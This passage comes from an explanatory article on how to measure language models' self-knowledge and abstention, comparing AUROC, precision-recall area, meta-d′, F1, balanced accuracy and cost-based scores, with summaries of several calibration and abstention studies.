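| Precision-recall area | 0.05 / 0.33 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.84 / 1 |
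| Risk-coverage area (lower is better) | 0.95 / 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.5 / 0.23 / 0.15 |
| Generalized risk-coverage area (lower is better) | 0.475 / 0.458 / 0.451 | 0.25 / 0.158 / 0.125 |

On both risk-coverage measures, a model with 50% accuracy and a constant forecast scores better than a model with 5% accuracy and perfect confidence. This ranking is reasonable if the tester wants to know how many errors the whole system will make, since the more accurate model makes far fewer, but it is misleading as a measure of self-knowledge.

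### Is precision-recall area better for rare outcomes?

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common belief that precision-recall area gives a better evaluation than AUROC when positive cases are rare. They used language models to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found that authors often made the claim without a citation or cited papers that do not argue for it.

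Their mathematical argument compares the two areas directly. For each correct answer with confidence t, let F(t) be the share of incorrect answers with higher confidence, and S(t) the share of all answers with higher confidence. If there are no ties, then, averaging over the correct answers,

AUROC = 1 − average of F(t)
precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − a) × average of F(t)/S(t)

S(t) is small near the top of the ranking, so dividing by it makes mistakes there count for more. Suppose a model gets one of 100 questions right. Moving the correct answer from second place to first raises the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.5 to 1. Moving it from 51st place to 50th raises the area by 0.0004. AUROC rises by 1/99 in both cases.

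McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of ranking measure should depend on which mistakes matter most, regardless of class balance. Someone who has time to check only the model's five most confident proofs cares about the top of the ranking, so precision-recall area suits them. The mathematician from earlier sections, who would check any proof with a 2% chance of being correct, loses most when a correct proof ranks near the bottom. Precision-recall area gives those mistakes the least weight, so it suits the mathematician less well, even though correct proofs are just as rare for both people.

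The paper also warns about tests that combine groups with different rates of positive cases. In a simulation with rates of 5% and 1%, the researchers repeatedly chose the best of several small random reorderings. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, while choosing by precision-recall area improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group. In experiments on four real datasets, precision-recall area similarly favored the higher-rate group where the rates differed a lot, but results were mixed where they were closer. A self-knowledge test that combines trivia with research mathematics could have the same problem, with its precision-recall area depending mostly on the trivia.

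At 5% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.868 sounds impressive, and a reader might not guess that 60% of the picked answers are wrong. Precision shows this immediately, so the popular belief has some basis. But a tester can report precision at a useful threshold without making the area under the precision-recall curve the main measure.

### Adjusting for how well the model performs

AUROC can also differ between tasks for a reason unrelated to self-knowledge. Suppose a person has to say whether each of many faint patterns tilts left or right. In the standard model from psychology, the evidence from each pattern is a number with random noise. The numbers from left-tilting and right-tilting patterns follow two bell curves of equal width, and d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. An ideal observer answers according to which side of the midpoint the number falls on,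 and is more confident the further the number is from the midpoint.

When d′ rises from 1 to 2, this observer's accuracy rises from 69% to 84%, and the AUROC of its confidence rises from 0.66 to 0.80. The observer makes perfect use of the evidence in both cases, so AUROC rises only because the task gets easier.

Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need for its confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the observed confidence does. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio, which *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes as adjusting for task difficulty. An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence is as informative as expected from the person's performance. A person with a d′ of 2 but a confidence AUROC of only 0.66 would have a meta-d′ of about 1 and an M-ratio of about 0.5.

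The correction requires a choice between two alternatives. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that open-ended questions don't provide one, because the model can give any answer and so has no pair of states to tell apart. If a tester treats "correct" and "incorrect" as the two states, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so the M-ratio is close to 1 whatever the model knows about itself. Cacioli used the M-ratio in an earlier version of the paper and replaced it for this reason. The results across subjects that *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* cites come from that earlier work.

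Meta-d′ would be of little use on very hard tests, even with two-choice questions. A model that knows nothing gets about half of them right by guessing, so its d′ is close to zero. This makes the M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′, unstable.

Cacioli instead measures how much knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about correctness. The measure is the mutual information between the two divided by the entropy of correctness, which is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it fully determines correctness. Both informed forecasters get 0.38 because mutual information depends only on how confidence sorts the answers. This equals the logarithmic skill score of "calibrated and informed". The measure still varies somewhat with accuracy, and would be 0.46 with the same h and f at 50% accuracy.

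Cacioli tested four small open models on 5,000 trivia questions, taking the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the model's confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Normalized information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.847 | 0.300 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.792 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.833 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.760 | 0.151 |

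The least accurate model has the most informative confidence, and the most accurate model has the least informative. This could be a coincidence, since there are only four models, and on a second set of questions the rankings by information and by accuracy were uncorrelated. AUROC and normalized information rank the models identically on the trivia questions. Cacioli points out that normalizing makes almost no difference here because all four accuracies give nearly the same entropy, so the results can't show whether it would help on a test where most answers are wrong.

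### Reporting overestimation and AUROC separately

Most researchers who want to measure ranking and calibration separately report two numbers. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. They switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its estimate. For each model they reported the mean estimate minus the share of tasks solved, and the AUROC of the estimates.

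Every model overestimated its success, and most had an AUROC above 0.5. The more capable Claude models overestimated less and tended to have a higher AUROC, while the Llama and GPT models showed neither trend. But most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models. As with calibration error on *Humanity's Last Exam*, overestimation can fall just because a model solves more tasks. The trend in AUROC is therefore better evidence that Claude models were learning to judge their own abilities.

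A second experiment shows why the two numbers matter separately. The models were offered nine coding contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1, and an incorrect one cost $1. The models could decline any contract, and they saw the results of the ones they accepted. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one, so accepting every contract had an expected profit of zero, the same as declining every one. They ran 512 of these sequences.

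By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the offers, and its profits rose, although its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1's AUROC improved slightly, but it kept accepting too many contracts and made almost no profit. The models generally accepted a contract when their stated chance of success was above some threshold, so Sonnet gained mostly by becoming more cautious, which AUROC does not measure.

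In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer programming tasks and gave a new estimate after each action, such as running a command. Only four of the ten had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting their work than at the first step, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know a task. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose at first, because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve, and then fell below its starting value as their confidence slowly grew on tasks they would fail.

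### How precise is an AUROC?

Barkan and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for their AUROCs, which matter much more when correct answers are scarce. If only the AUROC and the numbers of answers are available, a tester can use an approximation published by Hanley and McNeil in 1982. For an AUROC of A with n₁ correct and n₀ incorrect answers, it is

standard error² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

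where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ estimates the chance that two random correct answers both rank above one random incorrect answer, and Q₂ the chance that one correct answer ranks above two incorrect ones. These terms are needed because the pairs are not independent. The invented test has 47,500 pairs, but only 50 correct answers, and each appears in 950 pairs.

The formula gives a standard error of about 0.10 for the 100-conjecture study's AUROC of 0.714, which is based on nine successes and 78 failures. The next table shows how the standard error would change with different numbers of successes and failures.

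| Correct | Incorrect | Standard error for an AUROC of 0.714 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 78 | 0.101 |
| 9 | 780 | 0.098 |
| 43 | 44 | 0.055 |
| 90 | 780 | 0.032 |

Adding 702 failures to the study would barely have reduced the error. If the original 87 problems had been split almost evenly between successes and failures, the error would have been about half as large. As the number of incorrect answers grows, the squared standard error approaches (Q₂ − A²)/n₁, which only more correct answers can reduce. For a standard error of 0.05 at this AUROC, a tester needs about 35 correct answers, or roughly 350 questions at 10% accuracy and 1,750 at 2%.

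The formula assumes a particular shape for the confidence distributions. The method of DeLong and colleagues, which Barkan and colleagues used, does not need this assumption because it measures how much the result varies between answers. It gives almost the same standard error for the numbers of successes and failures in the conjecture study's confidence bands, and about 93% of the variance comes from the nine successes. In the invented test, the standard error is 0.029, and 98% of the variance comes from the 50 correct answers.

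An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.714 runs from 0.52 to 0.91, which barely excludes the 0.5 expected from guessing. Calculating the interval on the log-odds scale, which keeps it between 0 and 1, gives 0.49 to 0.87. Both intervals are too narrow, because some of the solved problems shared an argument. If the nine successes count as only six independent ones, the standard error rises to 0.12 and both intervals include 0.5.

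A few answers can change the AUROC substantially. In an alternative count, Khaitan and colleagues scored all 92 problems that were open when the model gave its probabilities. Counting the two solutions that exploited missing conditions as successes lowers the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.660 but changes the Brier score only from 0.350 to 0.347.

Grading mistakes also do more damage when few answers are correct, for the same reason. If a grader accepted 1% of the wrong answers in the invented test, it would mark about ten wrong answers as correct along with the 50 that are, and the informed forecasters' AUROC would fall from 0.87 to about 0.81. At 50% accuracy, the same error rate would barely change it. Large grading errors matter even on balanced tests. Cacioli found that an automatic grader had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers, often because the right name appeared inside a longer sentence.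 With better grading, Mistral's AUROC fell from 0.855, the highest of the four models, to 0.792, the third highest.

Very accurate models pose the opposite problem because they make too few errors. In *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) tested models on 172 Spanish medical examination questions, in Spanish and in English. Several of these models return a probability for each listed answer without writing any text. GPT-6 Luna got only four questions wrong in each language, which the researchers considered too few to assess discrimination. They reported an AUROC only for models with at least five correct and five incorrect answers.

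Five is still very few, as their second test shows. It used 52 descriptions of patients, each with a list of possible diagnoses.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 26 | 26 | 0.737 | 0.598–0.859 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40 | 12 | 0.872 | 0.749–0.957 |
| Laya | 5 | 47 | 0.323 | 0.031–0.729 |

The interval for Laya's AUROC runs from an almost completely reversed ranking to one about as good as Jev's, so the estimate is only weak evidence that Laya was more confident when it was wrong. Madrid-García and colleagues were right to withhold the AUROC for GPT-6 Luna on the examination questions, but their minimum of five was too low to exclude Laya's almost uninformative result.

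### Balancing the question set

A tester can avoid class imbalance by choosing which answers to score. The simplest method is to keep all the correct answers and draw an equal number of incorrect ones at random. In the invented test, this would leave 50 of each. "Always 0%" would then have a Brier score of 0.50, the same as its class-balanced score, so it would not look like self-knowledge.

Balancing does not add correct answers. The informed forecasters' AUROC would still average 0.868, but discarding 900 incorrect answers would raise its standard error from 0.029 to 0.033.

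Balancing the sample also makes calibrated confidence look wrong. In the balanced sample, about 93% of the picked answers and 18% of the others are correct. This is the same shift in the odds as with class weights. "Calibrated and informed" still assigns these answers confidences of 40% and 1.11%, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.32. "Overconfident and informed" looks underconfident, because its confidences of 70% and 10% are below the new rates.

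A sample balanced on one set of answers may not stay balanced when the model answers again. If the success rates are again 40% for the picked questions and 1.11% for the others, the model would get only about 18 of the 100 sampled questions right, because most of the questions it had answered correctly were ones it usually fails. The average confidence of "calibrated and informed" on the sample is also 18%, so it would be calibrated for the new answers.

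Balance also depends on the model. Barkan and colleagues drew half the tasks for their coding contracts from 271 that every tested model had solved and half from 193 that every model had failed. When GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, the researchers had to replace the tasks on which these models' results differed from those of earlier models. As models improve, they solve more of the tasks that earlier models failed, so a balanced set becomes too easy.

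The requirement that all models agree also excluded the other 676 of the 1,140 tasks. Models differ on these tasks, which probably include many that a model solves only some of the time. The tasks that were kept may be easier to separate into solvable and unsolvable, so an AUROC on this set may not match the AUROC on the full set. Choosing a separate balanced set for each model would keep more tasks, but the models would then answer different questions.

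These problems don't arise when the model judges something other than its own answers. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built EDB-Bio, a set of about 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. Each comes with results from related experiments, and the model gives the probability that a direct test supports the hypothesis. The researchers balanced the set so that half the hypotheses in each of three fields are supported. A hypothesis has the same label whichever model judges it, so the set is balanced for every model. A constant forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

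Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25. The classes are balanced, so imbalance cannot explain the disagreement between the two measures. The models ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but their probabilities were generally too low. Telling them to start from 50% modestly improved calibration but worsened the ranking. Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model as a classifier, and it reached a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.820.

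The low probabilities are errors on this test, but they might not be in a laboratory. The original data were not balanced, and if most hypotheses of this kind are false, a model with no other information would be right to start below 50%. Igoe and colleagues also trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third. Its calibration carried over but its ability to rank hypotheses did not, and they suggest that the shared 50% rate may explain this. A classifier that had learned to keep its average probability near 50% would look well calibrated in all three fields, but it would be badly overconfident about hypotheses that are mostly false.

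## Yes-or-no tests of whether a model knows

Many tests of self-knowledge reduce a model's confidence to "I know" or "I don't know". The tester either asks the model directly or counts any confidence above 50% as "I know". When nearly all of a model's answers are wrong, it can score very well on such a test by always answering "I don't know".

On the invented test of 1,000 questions, it would be right 95% of the time. "Overconfident and informed", with a cut at 50%, says "I know" about the 100 picked answers and "I don't know" about the other 900:

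| | Answer correct | Answer incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know" | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| "I don't know" | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Its judgements are right on 40 + 890 answers, or 93%, which is less than the 95% for "always 0%", even though it identifies 40 of the 50 correct answers. "Calibrated and informed" never gives more than 40%, so at this cut it says "I don't know" every time and gets the same result as "always 0%". With a cut between 1.11% and 40%, it would produce the table above.

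### Scoring the two-by-two table

The share of judgements that are right, 93% here, is the judgement accuracy, as distinct from the model's accuracy on the questions, which is 5%. Testers also use several other measures. With "I know" as the positive class, precision is again 40% (40 of the 100 "I know" judgements are right) and recall is 80% (40 of the 50 correct answers get an "I know"). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

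F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers judged "I know" and the share of incorrect answers judged "I don't know". The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between judgement and outcome, with each coded as 0 or 1. For this table it is

(40 × 890 − 60 × 10) / √(100 × 900 × 50 × 950) = 0.54

| Measure | Overconfident and informed | Always "I don't know" | Always "I know" |
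|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement accuracy | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Precision of "I know" | 0.40 | undefined | 0.05 |
| Recall of "I know" | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| F1, "I know" positive | 0.53 | 0 | 0.10 |
| F1, "I don't know" positive | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.54 | 0 by convention | 0 by convention |

The two F1 scores differ so much because F1 ignores correct judgements about the negative class. F1 equals 2T/(2T + errors), where T is the number of correct positive judgements. There are 70 errors whichever class is positive, but T is 40 when "I know" is positive and 890 when "I don't know" is positive. A model that always gives the positive response has an F1 of 2s/(1 + s), where s is the share of questions in the positive class. Its F1 is 0.97 when s is 95% and 0.10 when s is 5%.

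An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which class is positive and how common it is. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) doesn't specify its positive class, describing it as, for example, unknown questions "or the chosen category". *KnowRL* (2025), which trains models to recognise the limits of their knowledge, uses F1 as a balanced view of precision and recall, but F1 doesn't give equal weight to the questions a model can answer and those it can't.

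### How precision depends on accuracy

In the notation used for AUROC, h is the recall of "I know" and f is the false-alarm rate (the share of incorrect answers judged "I know"). With accuracy a, a share ah of all the answers is correct and judged "I know", and a share (1 − a)f is incorrect and judged "I know". So

precision = ah / (ah + (1 − a)f)

In the next table, h stays at 0.80 and f at 0.063, as in the invented test, and only the accuracy changes. Balanced accuracy is therefore 0.87 in every row.

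| Accuracy | Precision | F1, "I know" | F1, "I don't know" | F1 of always "I don't know" | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| 2% | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.38 |

As accuracy falls, the F1 for "I know" gets worse and the F1 for "I don't know" gets better, although the model still separates right answers from wrong ones equally well. The fall in precision is still a problem for users, because a larger share of the answers the model claims to know will be wrong. Keeping precision at 50% with a recall of 80% would require a false-alarm rate of at most 4.2% at 5% accuracy, and at most 1.6% at 2% accuracy.

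### Setting the cut from costs

A 50% cut makes sense if a wrong answer is exactly as bad as a needless refusal, which is an "I don't know" when the answer would have been right. As with the decision thresholds discussed earlier, other costs call for other cuts. If a wrong answer costs W and a needless refusal costs R, an answer with a chance p of being right is worth giving when

p > W / (W + R)

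If a wrong answer is four times as bad as a needless refusal, the cutoff for answering should be 80%, and if the reverse is true, 20%. At 20%, "calibrated and informed" would answer the 100 picked questions.

Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends scoring decisions by their expected cost, which here is

expected cost = W × (share of questions answered wrongly) + R × (share needlessly refused)

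To make the result easier to read, Ferrer divides it by the cost of the best constant decision. Always answering costs W(1 − a) and always refusing costs Ra, so the divisor is the smaller of these. A normalized cost above 1 means the model would have done better to make the same decision every time. The next table shows the informed forecasters' decision costs from earlier, now normalized, and adds a cut of 5%.

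| Cost of a needless refusal, if a wrong answer costs 1 | Cut | Calibrated and informed | Overconfident and informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 2% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 19 | 5% | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 1.40 is the 70 errors that "overconfident and informed" makes at the 50% cut divided by the 50 errors from always refusing. Answering the 100 picked questions avoids 40 needless refusals but produces 60 wrong answers, so it is better than always refusing only if a needless refusal is more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrong answer.

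At cuts of 2% and 5%, "overconfident and informed" answers every question, because it never gives a probability below 10%. The formula for the cut works only if the probabilities are calibrated. When they aren't, Ferrer advises correcting them first or testing different cuts on data to find a better one.

Judgement accuracy gives equal weight to a needless refusal and a wrong answer. Balanced accuracy, like the class-balanced Brier score, gives a needless refusal 19 times the weight of a wrong answer when the model answers 5% of questions correctly. This ratio depends on how hard the test is, so it would match how much each error matters to a user only by coincidence.

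F1 and the Matthews correlation don't give false positives and false negatives fixed weights. Ferrer illustrates this with classifiers that look for 100 rare cases among 1,000. Each of the three below makes 90 mistakes.

| Rare cases missed | False alarms | Normalized cost, equal costs | Normalized cost, misses count double | F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
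| 45 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

When both kinds of mistake cost the same and two classifiers have the same total cost, F1 favours the one that assigns more cases to the rare class. Ferrer objects that this is not good in itself, and that a tester who cares more about misses should give them a higher cost, as in the fourth column. The Matthews correlation can also differ between classifiers with the same number of mistakes. With 250 mistakes on 1,000 cases split evenly between the two classes, it is 0.58 if all the mistakes are of one kind and 0.50 if they are divided evenly between the two kinds.

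To calculate expected cost, someone has to decide how much each kind of error matters, which is difficult when the model is general-purpose. If a tester reports recall, the false-alarm rate and accuracy, readers can work out the expected cost themselves.

Ferrer also points out that there can be more decisions than classes. A language model might be able to look something up instead of answering or refusing. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer, 2 for a needless refusal and 1 for a search that always succeeds. The model should answer if its confidence is above 90%, refuse if it is below 50%, and search in between. A single yes-or-no judgement can't distinguish these three cases.

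### Trivia before and after new training

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's judgement of what it knows keeps up with new facts it learns in further training. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, whether it could answer each trivia question in a set correctly, and counted its response as "yes" if it gave "yes" a higher probability than "no". They report the false-alarm rate, which they call illusion, and the share of correctly answered questions that got a "no", which they call omission.

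Their summary measure, "Bias", is the average of the two rates, made negative if the omission rate is higher. Its absolute value is 1 minus balanced accuracy, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 0.5 regardless of class balance. The name is misleading, because a model with rates of 40% and 10% has a smaller "Bias" than one with 30% for both, even though the first model's errors are more one-sided.

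The original model got 67% of 1,000 held-out questions right. It answered "yes" for 68% of the questions it got wrong and "no" for 12% of those it got right, so its "Bias" was 0.40. These rates imply a judgement accuracy of about 69%, barely better than the 67% it would have scored by always answering "yes".

Ordinary training on 5,000 other questions raised the model's accuracy on those questions to 87%. The model then judged almost every question answerable, and its "Bias" was 0.50, no better than giving the same response every time. Judgement accuracy would not have shown this failure, because always saying "yes" was now right 87% of the time.

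Fu and colleagues' own training method, which also trains the judgements, reduced illusion on the held-out questions to 43%, but omission rose to 18%. Accuracy was 69% and judgement accuracy about 74%. Whether the improvement matters to a user depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a needless refusal. If they are equally bad, the normalized cost falls from 0.93 to 0.85. If a wrong answer is three times as bad, it falls from 1.12 to 0.76, so the original model's judgements were worse than always refusing and the new ones are clearly better. A 75% threshold would suit that second case better than the 50% threshold used for these figures.

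Training can also lower the share of questions a model answers correctly. When Fu and colleagues trained only the judgements of the smallest model they tested, the accuracy of its answers fell from 20% to 6%. Always saying "no" would have been right 80% of the time before training and 94% afterwards, so the model's judgement accuracies before and after could not be compared directly.

### Questions that nobody could answer

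Abstention tests include questions that a model should decline to answer. For *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote 700 answerable questions about the video game Minecraft and 300 about features that the game's wiki documented only after a cut-off date. The models could search an older copy of the wiki, which didn't mention these features. The class shares are the same for every model, unlike in the trivia test.

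A model that always answered would make the right decision on 70% of the questions and have an F1 of 0.82 with answering as the positive class. A model that always declined would have an F1 of 0.46 with declining as the positive class. Thakur and colleagues instead report the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines and the share of answerable questions that it attempts. Neither depends on the 70–30 split. Both are needed because a model that always declined would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

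The second measure doesn't depend on whether the attempted answers are right, so a model could score 100% without being able to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Thakur and colleagues measure answer quality separately.

Models sometimes deny that the thing they are asked about exists, which is neither an answer nor an admission of ignorance. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B replied that the item was not recognised in the game and would therefore give none. The item exists, but it first appeared in the wiki after the cut-off. Thakur and colleagues don't count such denials as correct abstentions. Under this rule, when models had no access to the wiki, turning on extended reasoning reduced correct abstention in eight of 13 models, by 14 percentage points on average. They report that this finding changes if denials count as abstentions.

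*AbstentionBench* (2025), which combines 20 datasets, reports precision, recall and F1 with abstention as the positive class. Precision is close to 1 for most models on most of the datasets, and the paper concludes from this that models rarely decline questions they should answer. But precision also depends on how common unanswerable questions are. If 90% of a dataset's questions were unanswerable, a model that declined half of the unanswerable questions and a fifth of the answerable ones would have a precision of 0.96.

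When precision is close to 1, F1 depends almost entirely on recall, and *AbstentionBench* finds that F1 and recall mostly rank models in the same order. *TIAR* (2026), a method for training models to abstain, uses F1 on this benchmark as its main measure and reports accuracy separately. Accuracy matters here because a model that always declines has a recall of 1 and, on a dataset that is 90% unanswerable, an F1 of 0.95.

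### Points for declining to answer

Another approach is to let a model decline to answer without losing points. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult factual questions and told them that it was better to abstain than to be wrong. A correct answer adds one point, an incorrect answer subtracts one, and abstaining scores zero. The index is the average number of points per question, multiplied by 100.

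This index is net benefit at a threshold of 50%, the measure that Assel and colleagues prefer for medical tests, multiplied by 100. On the invented test, always declining scores 0, perfect self-knowledge scores 5 and "overconfident and informed" scores −2. A model can therefore have a low index either because it knows little or because it misjudges what it knows.

The highest accuracy in the paper was 39%, and only three models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model declining every question would have ranked fourth. They consider this rare in practice, since every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

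Newer models score well above zero. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, Claude Fable 5 leads with an index of 43 and an accuracy of 65%. If it had answered every question, it would have scored at least 30, so declining some added at most 13 points.

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. Claude Fable 5's other figures imply a rate of about 63%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate on the page, at 1%. A model that always declined to answer would have a rate of 0%, so this measure needs to be read alongside accuracy.

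Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They told ten models that a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points and abstaining earned nothing. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only when its probability of being correct is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. One test used 128 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* at each penalty. The models answered almost every question, however high the penalty.

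The researchers then ignored the models' decisions and applied the best cutoff to their stated confidence. The table gives results for three models on *Humanity's Last Exam*, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ.

| Model | Own decisions | Best cut on stated confidence | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | 0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | 0 |
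| Qwen3-Next-Think | −0.790 | −0.369 | 0 |

All ten models still score below zero with the cut, so always abstaining would have raised their scores more, without using the stated confidence at all. The paper treats the large gains from the cut as confirmation that this confidence is often useful, but at these penalties they show only that the models should have declined more often. A model with calibrated confidence would not be expected to score below zero at the best cut, so the negative scores also suggest overconfidence on the questions the models still answered.

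These results can be reconciled with those from the coding contracts, where Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions were approximately rational given their overestimates of success. In that experiment, a failed contract always cost as much as a successful one earned. In the experiment with varying penalties, the models' decisions also mostly agreed with their stated confidence when the penalty was 5 or less, but no longer did at 10 and above. A model can therefore appear to act sensibly on its confidence when the stakes are equal, yet fail to become more cautious when the penalty for mistakes rises.
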